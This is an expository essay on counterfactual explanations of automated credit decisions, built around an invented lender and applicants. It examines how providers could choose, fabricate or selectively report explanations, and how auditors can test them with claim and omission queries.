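# Can counterfactual explanations resist fabricated justifications of automated decisions?

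## What a counterfactual explanation claims

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. A lender gives one when it tells an unsuccessful applicant that they would have got the loan with €6,000 more income. Organisations use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan or a job interview, and the people affected usually want to know why. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering them with counterfactuals, which do not require anyone to describe how the software works inside. They hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what they could do to get a different one, which the literature calls recourse.

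Counterfactual explanations are also attractive because anyone who can run the system can test them by changing the input as stated and seeing whether the decision changes. People disagree about whether this guards against invented reasons.

That dispute involves the provider, which is the organisation that makes the decision and issues the explanation, and the recipient, who is the person the decision is about. It also involves the auditor, an outsider such as a regulator, court expert or researcher who checks the provider's statements. The provider has the system and can run it as often as it likes, while the recipient typically has only a letter. What an auditor can do depends on their access to the system, above all on how freely they can submit queries. A query is one input submitted to see what the system decides.

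### Decisions, models and Ana's loan

In an automated decision, software chooses among fixed options, such as granting or refusing credit, based on recorded inputs. The software contains a model, a mathematical function that turns the inputs into a number. The software usually decides by comparing that number with a threshold, sometimes after further steps. For example, a lender may accept an applicant with a high estimated risk of default if the interest rate is high enough.

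Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show why the difference between score and decision matters for explanations. They take three inputs, each equal to 1, and the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃. The decision is positive when the score is at least 1, and here the score is 22. SHAP, a popular method that assigns each input a weight for its effect on the score, gives A₃ a weight of 10 and the other two 6 each. But setting A₃ to zero leaves a score of 2 and the same decision. The decision changes only if A₁ and A₂ are both set to zero. Telling a recipient that A₃ was "most important" would be true of the score but would not explain the decision.

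The running example is an invented lender that scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of euros, twice their years in their current job, and 6 if they are male. It approves anyone who scores 40 or more. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts decisions based on it. Ana is a woman who earns €28,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 34 and the lender refuses her. She would have scored 40 if she had earned €6,000 more, been in her job three years longer, or been a man.

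| Ana's file | Income | Years × 2 | Male | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 28 | 6 | 0 | 34 | Refuse |
| €6,000 more income | 34 | 6 | 0 | 40 | Approve |
| Three more years in the job | 28 | 12 | 0 | 40 | Approve |
| Male instead of female | 28 | 6 | 6 | 40 | Approve |

A lender could print this formula on the back of the refusal letter, but most real models are too large for that. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three inputs had 941 weights.

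Their definition has a fixed form: the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another score if those variables had other values *and all other variables remained constant*. The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose Ana gets her €6,000 by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job drop to zero, so her score is 34 again and the lender refuses her again, even though its letter was true.

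A counterfactual explanation also makes no claim about the world outside the system. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a report of someone's beliefs: a person may trust a man because he is a Capricorn, and would stop trusting him if he were not, whether or not star signs have any bearing on trustworthiness. Similarly, "€6,000 more would have got you the loan" can be true whether or not income is related to repayment. Fernández-Loría and colleagues see this narrowness as an advantage because causes in nature are hard to establish, whereas with a computer system one can change the input and observe the output directly.

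### Finding a counterfactual by search

With a model of any size, somebody has to look for the change. Training a model means adjusting its weights to fit the data. The search that Wachter and colleagues describe holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the recipient's actual set of inputs and x′ is a candidate alternative. The function f is the model, f(x′) is its output for the candidate, and y′ is the target output. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from y′. The function d measures how far the candidate is from the actual inputs, and λ sets how much weight missing the target gets relative to that distance. For Ana, x is (28, 3, female), f computes her score and y′ is 40.

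Everything then hangs on what "far" means. Is €6,000 a bigger change than three years in a job? Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among people, as measured by the median absolute deviation (MAD). To compute it for input k, take the median value, list how far each person lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The total is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

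Suppose the lender's records hold five applicants, Ana among them, with incomes of 20, 24, 28, 36 and 60 thousand euros. The median income is 28, the distances from it are 8, 4, 0, 8 and 32, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation, is 8. It would still be 8 if the top earner made a million, and this resistance to outliers is one reason to prefer it to the standard deviation. Suppose the same applicants have spent 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12 years in their jobs, which gives a median absolute deviation of 2. Dividing each change by the matching deviation gives 6/8 = 0.75 for a €6,000 rise in income and 3/2 = 1.5 for three more years in the job. The search favours smaller values, so of these two changes it favours the rise in income.

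Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce short explanations. A plain squared distance spreads the change over more features, so the counterfactual would have Ana earning €1,200 more and staying 2.4 years longer. Wachter and colleagues found a more extreme case in their law-school data. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. Using squared distance, the counterfactual grade average was 8.4, far outside the expected range. Using the weighted distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 34.9.

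The formula doesn't provide a usable weight for a change of sex. When an input takes only two values and one is more common than the other, its median absolute deviation is zero, so someone has to set the weight by hand. A low weight makes "if you were a man" the nearest counterfactual for Ana, and a high enough weight prevents that.

The effect of λ is easiest to see when only Ana's income can change. At λ = 0.01, the search leaves her income unchanged, even though her score misses the target. It returns an increase of €5,375 at λ = 0.1 and about €5,938 at λ = 1, and the increase approaches €6,000 as λ grows. The search therefore runs repeatedly with larger and larger λ until the result is close enough to the target. That result may still fall short of the threshold. With €5,938 more, Ana would score 39.94 and the lender would refuse her. A counterfactual is valid only if the model's decision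 changes when someone runs the model with the stated change, and a search result needs that check before anybody puts it in a letter.

### The smallest set of inputs that flips the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation differently, as a set of inputs with no new target values attached. Each input first gets a reference value, such as the average among applicants. Write C(I) = c for the decision c that the system gives in case I, and I′(E) for the same case after every input in the set E has taken its reference value. The set E explains the decision if two conditions hold:

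- C(I′(E)) ≠ c, so replacing the whole set changes the decision;
- C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ contained in E, so nothing in the set is superfluous.

They call a set that meets the first condition causal and one that meets the second irreducible. The five applicants average €33,600 in income and 4.6 years in the job. Ana scores 39.6 with average income and 37.2 with average tenure, so neither replacement alone reverses the refusal. With both she scores 42.8, which does. The pair {income, years} is therefore an explanation, which the lender could phrase as "refused because your income and time in the job are below average". If three of the five are men and the lender uses the most common value as its reference for sex, {sex} alone is also an explanation.

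So the same refusal yields "€6,000 more income" under one definition and "income and years together" under the other, and neither answer is wrong. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, help to sort this out by distinguishing two basic forms. A sufficient reason gives new values that would change the outcome, and "€34,000 instead of €28,000" is of that form. A necessary reason picks out the part of the existing case that has to go. In their strict version, every alternative to that part must change the decision. Ana's income fails this standard, because at €29,000 the lender would still refuse her, and her years in the job fail it in the same way. Her sex passes, since the only other value on the form brings her to 40. (Fernández-Loría and colleagues ask for less, a change at one reference value only.)

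Some philosophers of science would say that none of these statements explains much. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that a satisfactory explanation also needs the causal equation behind the counterfactual. In Ana's case that equation is the lender's formula. She could work out from it that a year in the job counts the same as €2,000 and being a man the same as €6,000, but neither figure appears in the sentence about her income.

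### Explanation, justification and fabrication

An explanation states what the decision depended on, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the decision right. "A man with your file would have got the loan" explains Ana's refusal well but does nothing to justify it. The lender might justify its use of income by showing that people who earn more repay more often, and this could be true whether or not income made the difference for Ana.

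Practical guidance often conflates explanation with justification. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations that use AI, describes the primary aim of explaining as "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. It also calls for the reasoning behind the outcome and evidence of responsible design. Still, an organisation that sees its task as justification has a motive to look for the most defensible account of a refusal, which may not be the accurate one.

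A fabricated justification is a reason supplied after a decision to defend it, which misstates or hides what the decision depended on. Every sentence in it may be true. People often produce such reasons. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) quotes the observation that people pressed for reasons create plausible ones on the spot, and that listeners accept them as some insight into the speaker's mind. Engineers have deliberately built systems that do something similar. The method in *Rationalization* (2017) translates a software agent's states and actions into the words a human would probably use in its place. The paper acknowledges that the result need not reflect the true decision process, and hypothesizes that users will trust the agent more. That may be harmless when a robot narrates its movements, but in a refusal letter the extra trust would harm Ana.

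Babic and Cohen (2023) extend the complaint to the prevailing explanation algorithms in general, which they call "insincere-by-design" because they work after the fact. The charge concerns the method, so it applies even to providers who do not intend to deceive anyone. Counterfactuals are also produced after the fact, but one found by searching the deciding model itself does describe something that model does. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) note this usual defence in *Explanation Hacking*, then argue that counterfactual methods can still distort.

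An older name for an untestable account of this sort is the just-so story, after Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), which includes a tale of how the leopard got his spots. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould seems to have been the first to use the phrase dismissively, in 1978, against evolutionary explanations of behaviour. Defenders of those explanations replied that a hypothesis is no longer a just-so story once it predicts something that nobody has yet observed.

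*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) describes a related expectation and traces it to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, where a narrator can recount a robot's reasoning as if it were a person's. The paper links that expectation to proposals to regulate AI by requiring narrative explanations. A counterfactual can meet the defenders' standard better than a narrative can, because it includes a prediction. If someone resubmits Ana's file with €34,000 in the income field, the lender's system should approve it.

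### Four kinds of fabrication

The simplest fabrication is a false statement. Suppose the lender writes that €3,000 more income would have been enough. A single query shows that the formula then gives 37, which is still a refusal. This is a claim test, which means changing the factor the provider cited and seeing whether the decision changes as stated. A false counterfactual can also be an honest mistake, for example if a search stopped at €5,938.

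A provider can also choose a true statement in order to hide another. "With €6,000 more income you would have got the loan" passes the claim test but omits that the lender would have approved a man with Ana's income and tenure. Exposing this requires an omission test, which changes a factor the provider did not cite and checks whether the decision stays the same. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call a motivated search through the many available counterfactuals "explanation hacking". In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old a loan, mainly because of age. The bank could say either that someone five to ten years younger would have got the loan or that $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have secured it. They object to the second statement because it hides the most influential factor. Ana's case is less clear-cut because each of her three changes closes the same six-point gap and none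 carries more weight than the others. The omission is serious in her case because the unmentioned factor is a protected attribute. Ana cannot tell from the letter's wording whether the lender chose income to conceal this or because it was the smallest change.

A third possibility is that the statement is true of a model other than the one that made the decision. Suppose the lender builds a second formula, income plus twice the years in the job with approval at 40, and draws its explanations from that. Both formulas refuse Ana, and both would approve her if she earned €6,000 more. The lender then adds that a man with her file would also have been refused. The second formula gives him 34, but the formula that decided Ana's case gives him 40, which is enough for approval. The lender's added claim is false of the decision Ana received, but an auditor who tests the second formula will confirm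 it.

A provider can give a misleading explanation without meaning to. Many explanation methods build a simple approximation of a complex model around one case, and Wachter and colleagues warn that these approximations may be arbitrarily bad for other inputs. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, which are consistent with the model's behaviour, and finds that a narrow focus on plausibility can mislead people into trusting untrustworthy systems. For a respectable lender, a formula without a term for sex is the more plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful to the lender's model.

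The last kind is a true statement about a system that answers auditors differently. The auditor queries the right system, but it adds the six points for men only on real applications, not on the auditor's queries. The auditor submits Ana's file with the sex changed, gets 34 and a refusal, and reports that sex makes no difference. The report accurately describes the answers the auditor received, and repeating the query will only confirm it. Evidence that sex does matter is in the lender's customer files, such as that of a man with €28,000 a year and three years in his job who got the loan.

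## How a counterfactual check exposes an invented reason

A counterfactual explanation includes a prediction, so a single query can prove it wrong. If the lender tells Ana only that it "considered her overall circumstances", no query could count against that explanation. This difference is the main reason to think that counterfactuals resist fabrication.

### Testing the reason the provider gave

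Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because she had recently moved. The application form asks for an address, but the formula ignores it. The lender's reason implies the counterfactual that Ana would have got the loan if she had not moved. The auditor restores her old address, leaves the rest of her file alone and submits it. Her score stays at 34 and the system refuses her again. The auditor has shown that the stated reason is false without seeing the formula or knowing the real reason.

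Vaguer wording is harder to refute. If the lender had written only that the move "counted against" Ana, a second refusal with her old address restored would not disprove it, because that address could be worth five points and still leave her at 39, too low for the loan. An auditor who sees scores can rule this out at once, because the score did not change. An auditor who sees only decisions can first set Ana's income to €33,900, which brings her score to 39.9. Restoring her old address would then get her the loan if it were worth even a tenth of a point, but she is still refused.

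An explanation can also combine a false reason with a true one. "With €6,000 more income and your old address, you would have got the loan" passes the claim test, since the two changes together give 40. The auditor therefore also has to test each change alone. The extra income alone is enough, which shows that the address was unnecessary. This applies the requirement of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, described earlier, that an explanation contain nothing superfluous.

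Saying that Ana "needed" €9,000 more is a still stronger claim. That amount would have raised her score to 43 and got her the loan, but a query with an extra €6,000 shows that she could have got it with less.

### Testing a factor the provider left out

The true statement about €6,000 more income passes the claim test, so the auditor runs the omission test by resubmitting Ana's file with only her sex changed. The system approves the loan, which shows that Ana's refusal depended at least partly on her sex.

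The omission test is less informative when the decision stays the same. Bea, another applicant, is a woman who earns €20,000 and has been in her job for three years. She scores 26. Changing her sex to male raises her score to 32, which is still a refusal, so the auditor can truthfully report that Bea would have been refused as a man too. But she needs €14,000 more income to reach 40, while a man with the same file needs €8,000.

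Being male adds six points to the score, but this changes the decision only when those points carry the score across the threshold. A woman is refused where a man would be approved if her income and tenure together are worth at least 34 points but less than 40. Ana's file is just inside that range. The lender refuses both men and women below the range and approves both above it, so the omission test shows no difference there.

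The auditor can avoid this problem by moving Bea's file into the band before changing her sex. Raising her income to €28,000 makes her file the same as Ana's, and the test then works. The auditor can also compare the lowest incomes at which the lender would approve Bea and a man like her. If the auditor already knows that the lender would approve both at €52,000, he can find Bea's threshold of €34,000, to the nearest thousand, with five queries that each halve the remaining range. He can find the man's threshold of €28,000 with five more.

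### What a protected attribute in a counterfactual proves

Wachter and colleagues make a similar argument about protected attributes. If a counterfactual found by their method changes someone's race, that person's treatment depended on race. The inference relies on a distance measure in which every change adds distance, so the nearest counterfactual changes race only if doing so helps to reach the target.

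However, a counterfactual that does not change a protected attribute is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant, because the counterfactual describes only some of the things the decision depends on.

In their law-school example, Wachter and colleagues used a network with race as one of its three inputs and searched for the changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two black students, the changes included being white. One would also have needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.0, and the other a score of 35.8 instead of 28.5. For the three white students, only the exam score changed. A white student who saw only their own result would have found no sign that race affected anyone's prediction.

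Ana's letter about income has the same limitation. An auditor who wants to know about sex has to change it deliberately, because a search for the nearest counterfactual may never change it. Wachter and colleagues search for changes that alter a decision. They contrast this with work on fairness by Kusner and colleagues, who ask whether a decision would stay the same if the person were of another race or sex. An auditor using the omission test asks the same kind of question as Kusner and colleagues.

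Wachter and colleagues note that even if a counterfactual shows that a protected attribute influenced a decision, this does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because there may be a justification for using the attribute. They also expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

### Why nobody can rerun a loan officer

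Checking a person's reasons is much harder. Suppose a loan officer had refused Ana and blamed her income. An investigator could give the officer a second file, identical except for sex, but the officer might remember the first one or guess the purpose of the test. If the officer insists that a man would have got the same answer, the investigator cannot rerun the original decision to check.

The officer might also be sincere but mistaken. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination is hard to prove partly because people lie and partly because they do not know why they made their choice. It cites experiments in which Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders were present. The participants denied that the others had influenced them, even when the experimenters asked in every way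 they could think of. The experimenters had grounds to disbelieve them only because they could compare behaviour across conditions.

Listeners also do little to guard against invented reasons. In another experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier to copy five pages. When the person gave no reason, 60 percent of people agreed, compared with 94 percent when the person claimed to be in a rush. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93 percent, although it lost this advantage when the request was for 20 pages. Ana may read a refusal letter more closely because it matters more than five photocopies, but she would still have only its wording to judge it by.

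An algorithm is different because an investigator can ask how its decision on any candidate would have changed if a particular feature had been different. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that, in general, nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. One has to run it, but the claim and omission tests require nothing more.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) reach a similar view in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, where they survey when American law requires explanations. They find that an explanation typically has to show whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. To test whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, for example, someone can resubmit the application with only the race changed. They argue that a finding that it did is a legally sufficient explanation, and that the company need not reveal how its system works inside.

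Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people have one advantage over software, since they can usually give a reason afterwards without having prepared for the question, though that reason may be inaccurate and social pressure may shape it. Software gives reproducible results and isn't subject to social pressure, but its designers have to arrange in advance for it to store what a later test will need. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise want the law to require storage of every component, including the training data, and warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Many systems also let an employee overrule the software. Good records will show when that happened, but the employee's reasons are as hard to check as any other person's.

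### Evidence that a decision was fair

In *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, Leben (2023) argues that people affected by a decision mainly want to know whether it was justified, and care less about how the model works. On this view, an explanation is valuable to them as evidence about fairness, and Ana could use the results of these tests in that way.

Leben distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a decision was fair. Positive evidence shows that a change within the person's control would have led to a better decision. Negative evidence shows that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as group membership, would not have improved the decision. Both rest on the liberal egalitarian principle that only differences people could plausibly control justify treating them differently.

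These correspond closely to the two tests. A successful claim test on something Ana can control supplies the positive evidence, and an omission test that leaves the decision unchanged supplies the negative evidence. The lender's statement about income gives Ana positive evidence, provided she could have earned €6,000 more. The test on her sex then gives her direct evidence of unfairness.

Bea's refusal looks better by this standard. More income would have got her the loan and being a man would not, so she has both kinds of evidence that the lender treated her fairly. A defender of Leben's view could accept this, since the lender would also have refused a man with Bea's file. But the formula that refused her still favours men, and to qualify next year she would have to find €6,000 more than he would. Evidence that a particular decision was fair is therefore weaker than evidence that the rule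 behind it is fair.

### How many queries an explanation can save

An auditor who wants to learn about the rule could keep testing. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) work out how many queries this takes and how far explanations reduce the number. The auditor submits inputs to whoever holds the model and receives a decision and an explanation for each, to find out whether the model is sensitive to one chosen feature. The model is sensitive if at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature receive different decisions, and such a pair is called responsive. Ana's file and its male counterpart form a responsive pair, while Bea's and its counterpart do not.

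The simplest audit draws pairs at random until it finds a responsive one. If a share ε of all pairs is responsive, the chance of missing them in n independent draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping that chance below δ takes roughly

n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

pairs. If one pair in a hundred is responsive and the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of missing them all, that comes to about 300 pairs, or 600 queries.

Yadav and colleagues prove that one query returning a counterfactual explanation is enough to check whether any linear classifier uses a given input. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Their counterfactual is the nearest case, by straight-line distance, that gets the other decision. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and that direction is proportional to the weights. The counterfactual therefore changes every input except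 those with a weight of zero.

The lender's formula is linear, with weights of 1 for income in thousands, 2 for years in the job and 6 for being male. Bea is 14 points short. Treating every input as a number that can take any value, the change in each is

14 × weight / (1² + 2² + 6²)

This adds €341 to her income, 0.68 years to her time in the job and 2.05 to the entry for "male", where 0 means female and 1 means male. No person can have an entry of 2.05, so no lender would put it in a letter. But because the change isn't zero, the auditor learns from Bea's file that sex is a factor. Changing her sex and checking the decision did not reveal this.

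The result depends on which counterfactual the provider reports. Suppose the lender instead adds up absolute changes, as in the measure described earlier, and gives a change of sex a high weight. The nearest counterfactual for Bea then changes only her income, raising it by €14,000. An auditor who concluded that sex did not matter because it was unchanged would be wrong, for the reason Wachter and colleagues gave. In *XAudit*, the two sides avoid this by agreeing on the explanation method before the audit begins.

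Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. An "anchor" gives a range of inputs within which the decision almost always stays the same. Yadav and colleagues find that, in the worst case, it gives an auditor no information beyond the decision itself. For decision trees, which decide through a series of simple questions, they used the path of questions as the explanation. On a tree trained on income data, an auditor with these paths needed 11 queries on average to detect sensitivity to gender, compared with 248 for random testing. On the deepest tree trained on credit-default data, the figures were 54 and 905.

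All of these savings assume that the provider answers truthfully. Yadav and colleagues consider a provider whose decisions are correct but whose explanations may be false. One query checks whether a counterfactual is valid. Checking that it is the nearest one is harder, because the auditor must confirm that every input closer to the original gets the original decision. They suggest sampling these closer inputs and, whenever one gets a different decision, repeating the search among inputs closer than that one. A complete check may take too much computation to be practical for some kinds of model. An auditor who catches the provider lying can ignore its explanations and go back to random pairs. Explanations therefore save the most work when the provider is honest and an audit is least needed.

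### The charge of insincerity

Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, would doubt that explanations of this sort deserve so much attention. They call prevailing methods "insincere-by-design" as part of a broader complaint that such explanations are not unique, do not give the actual reasons and are produced after the fact. They conclude that these explanations guide action poorly, do not reveal the real reasons and cannot support judgments of blame.

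In a 2025 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Nicholson Price explains why the insincerity seems unavoidable. People ask for an explanation because the algorithm that made the decision is too complicated to understand, and a simpler approximation helps because they can understand it. The approximation must therefore differ from the algorithm, and nobody can guarantee that the simple reason is the real one.

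This is a good argument against explaining a decision with a simplified copy of the model. Wachter and colleagues make a related objection, comparing such copies to directions for a driver who wants to go north. A road that leads north on a short trip may double back on a longer one, so the right directions depend on how far the driver is going. A simplified model likewise depends on the range of cases it has to cover, and the recipient may not know that range.

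The argument does not apply to a counterfactual found by searching the model that made the decision, because simple facts can be true of a complicated model. Checking what the law-school network predicts for a student with an exam score of 34 does not require understanding its weights. Searching after the decision also matters little if the provider has kept the same model, because the answer was already fixed when the decision was made.

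Price adds that people may lose trust if they compare their explanations and find that the provider gave them different rules. Counterfactuals, however, can differ between people even when the rule is the same. The lender can truthfully tell Ana that she needed €6,000 more and Bea that she needed €14,000 more, because both figures come from the same formula.

This reply does not answer the whole charge. A decision can have several true counterfactuals, and the provider can still choose which to give. Counterfactuals also reveal little about blame. The test on Ana's file shows that the lender gives men an advantage, but not whether somebody wanted that advantage or it came from old lending records that nobody examined. To find out, an investigator has to look at how the lender built its system. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the one that builds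 it from past data, and argue that investigators can also examine the second by looking at its data and the objective it was given.

Where the stakes justify it, Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can understand directly, such as shallow decision trees and simple sums of weighted inputs. The lender's formula is already such a model. Anyone allowed to read it would see the six points for men and their effect on Bea without running a query. Babic and Cohen acknowledge that in some settings the understandable model is less accurate.

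### What the tests require

The check works only if the deciding model stays fixed or the provider keeps a copy. Suppose the lender refuses Ana in March and removes the six points it gives men in June. An auditor who submits her file in July will find that changing her sex makes no difference, although it would have made a difference in March. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend computing counterfactuals when the decision is made, or archiving the model and keeping logs that show its state at the time.

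The auditor must also be free to submit queries. If Ana tested the lender by reapplying with altered details, she would be making false statements on a loan application. Wachter and colleagues propose "auditing APIs", software connections through which individuals or outside auditors could request counterfactuals and perhaps compute them directly, under terms of service that allow it. A tight limit on queries affects the omission test most. The claim test usually needs only a few queries, because the provider has named the factor. With 20 uncited inputs, an auditor can change each one separately in 20 queries, but some factors may matter only together, and there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all.

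The check also requires the system to treat the auditor's queries as it treats real applications, and to answer them with the same model that made the decision. Yadav and colleagues concede that if a different model supplies every decision and explanation the auditor receives, the auditor cannot detect this by querying. They suggest that a trusted third party hold the real model and answer the queries instead.

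Finally, the auditor needs a full list of inputs and a way to change each one separately. Changing one input separately can be difficult even when the list is known. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that testing whether a security system that uses photographs discriminates by gender would require a second face similar in every way except gender. Leaving a protected attribute off the form does not solve the problem, because a system can reconstruct it from other data, such as shopping patterns. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that designers must be allowed to collect protected attributes to test for such reconstruction, and that the law should forbid using them for anything else.

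Auditors often have no list of the model's inputs. Leben describes a Californian named Joseph whom Bank of America refused a credit card despite his excellent credit score of 820. In its letter, the bank attributed the decision partly to another score, from a company called SageStream, which gave Joseph no satisfactory answer when he asked how it had calculated the score. SageStream's model used records that traditional credit scores usually leave out, including phone, cable and utility accounts. An auditor who did not know this would have had no reason to test the effect of changing Joseph's phone account.

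## Choosing the convenient explanation among several true ones

When the lender tells Ana that €6,000 more income would have got her the loan, it is choosing one of thousands of true explanations. Suppose its form records income in whole thousands of euros from 0 to 100, years in the current job from 0 to 40, and sex. The form then allows 8,282 different files, and the lender's formula approves 7,556 of them. Every approved file describes a valid counterfactual for Ana. For example, the lender could truthfully write that she would have got the loan with €90,000 a year and thirty years in her job.

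Nearly all of these files ask for more than she needed. Five do not:

| Change to Ana's file | Inputs changed | Distance, scaled by range |
|---|---|---|
| €6,000 more income | 1 | 0.06 |
| €4,000 more income and one more year in the job | 2 | 0.065 |
| €2,000 more income and two more years in the job | 2 | 0.07 |
| Three more years in the job | 1 | 0.075 |
| Male instead of female | 1 | 1 |

The lender can print any of the five explanations, and an auditor who runs the claim test will confirm it. The last is the only one from which Ana would learn that the lender favours men.

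Fernández-Loría and colleagues warn that the number of counterfactual explanations may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which would leave more explanations to choose from. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, counted them for models made of many decision trees, trained on 21 public data sets. For each of 3,755 decisions, they looked for every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible inputs, so all the results tied for nearest. In the 3,327 cases where the search finished within five minutes, the median was 19 tied counterfactuals, the mean about 118 and the maximum 17,697. Some of these give different values to the same input, so the number of distinct reasons is smaller.

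Having many explanations can help the recipient. A loan applicant who cannot earn more may be able to wait three years, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse counterfactuals may be more useful than the nearest one. But having many explanations becomes a problem when the explainer and the recipient want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) notes that even one counterfactual method can produce a large number of explanations, and it distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, whereas a bank that has refused a loan has little reason to give the applicant her best ground for complaint.

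### How scaling and ties settle the answer

The lender cannot print every valid counterfactual, so it needs a rule for selecting the one that goes in the letter. This rule consists of a model, a search method and a ranking. A common ranking prefers the explanation that changes the fewest inputs. For Ana, three explanations tie under this ranking, so something else must break the tie, perhaps the order of the boxes on the form.

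The order in which inputs are considered can matter even in a method that doesn't use distance. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with every input free to change. It then goes through the inputs one at a time, fixing each at its actual value if the inputs still free can reverse the decision. For Ana, the explanation is whichever input comes last. If the order is income, years, sex, the procedure returns "if you had been a man". In the opposite order, it returns the extra income.

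Another common ranking divides each change by the range of the input and puts the explanation with the smallest total first. Income runs from 0 to 100, so a rise of 6 counts as 0.06. Three years out of a possible 40 count as 0.075. Sex has only two values, so changing it spans the whole range and counts as 1, nearly seventeen times as much as the extra income.

Under this ranking, sex will never appear in a letter the lender sends to a refused woman. Being a man adds six points, but so does €6,000 of extra income, at a distance of 0.06. For every counterfactual that changes her sex, there is a nearer one that raises her income instead. Yet a policy of "scaling every input by its range and reporting the smallest change" sounds neutral, and it applies the same formula to every input.

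The scale also depends on whose records the lender uses. If the highest income on its books were €70,000, the rise in income would count as 6/70, or about 0.086, and the letter would advise Ana to stay in her job for three more years, even though her file and the formula used to refuse her would be the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes this point with two competing lenders. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the two could explain the same refusal differently, with nothing outside the data to settle which is right.

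Barocas and colleagues think the most sensible outside reference is how much money, effort or time a change would take. But that differs from one person to the next, and the provider rarely knows it. Using it would also push characteristics that nobody can change to the bottom of the list. They warn that counterfactuals might therefore conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race, and might even persuade people that the outcome depended on factors they could control.

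The lender has an innocent reason for leaving sex out of the explanation, because telling Ana that a man would have got the loan doesn't help her get one next year. But if she is deciding whether to complain, it is the most important thing the lender could tell her. Some software lets the user list the inputs that an explanation may change, and a lender that removes sex from the list to give practical advice runs exactly the same search as one that removes it to avoid a lawsuit.

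### How far different methods disagree

Providers can also choose among search methods. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) measures how much freedom this gives them. Brughmans, Melis and Martens ran ten counterfactual methods, plus SHAP and Anchors, two explanation methods of other kinds, on 40 data sets, with two kinds of model and 200 cases for each. This produced 192,000 explanations.

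For each case, they measured what share of the inputs was missing from at least one explanation and what share was present in at least one. With all ten counterfactual methods to choose from, a provider could leave any given input out of the explanation 99.6 percent of the time on average. Including a particular input was harder, and was possible for 62 percent of inputs with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and 63 percent with a neural network.

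The first figure, 99.6 percent, is less striking than it looks because a short explanation omits most inputs anyway. Of the ten methods, the one that changed the fewest inputs changed about 15 percent of them on average, so it left out about 85 percent by itself. The figure also covers avoiding only one input at a time. It doesn't estimate how often a provider could find a single explanation that avoids sex, marital status and family relationship together. Still, a lender that wants to keep only sex out of a letter will almost always have a method that does so.

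The share of inputs a provider could bring into an explanation calls for similar caution, because one method changed about 74 percent of all inputs in an average explanation, and many of those changes were probably superfluous. An auditor could discover this by testing the changes separately. The share ranged from about 20 percent to 100 percent across data sets but hardly differed between the two kinds of model. Methods that look for realistic cases tend to change more inputs, so they gave the provider more choice than methods that look only for near cases.

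*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists what nine counterfactual methods returned for one applicant in an Australian credit data set whom the model refused. One method found no counterfactual. Another changed only the applicant's other investments, a third changed only the bank account entry, and a fourth changed all fourteen inputs, including sex. The provider could have sent the applicant any of the eight counterfactuals.

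### What a provider gains by choosing

Goethals and colleagues group the motives for choosing a convenient explanation under liability, beliefs and profit. Hiding discrimination, which researchers call fairwashing, is the best-studied case. A provider may also want to shift blame. For example, after a crash, the manufacturer of a self-driving car could give a true explanation based on the weather or human error and leave out one based on the car's design.

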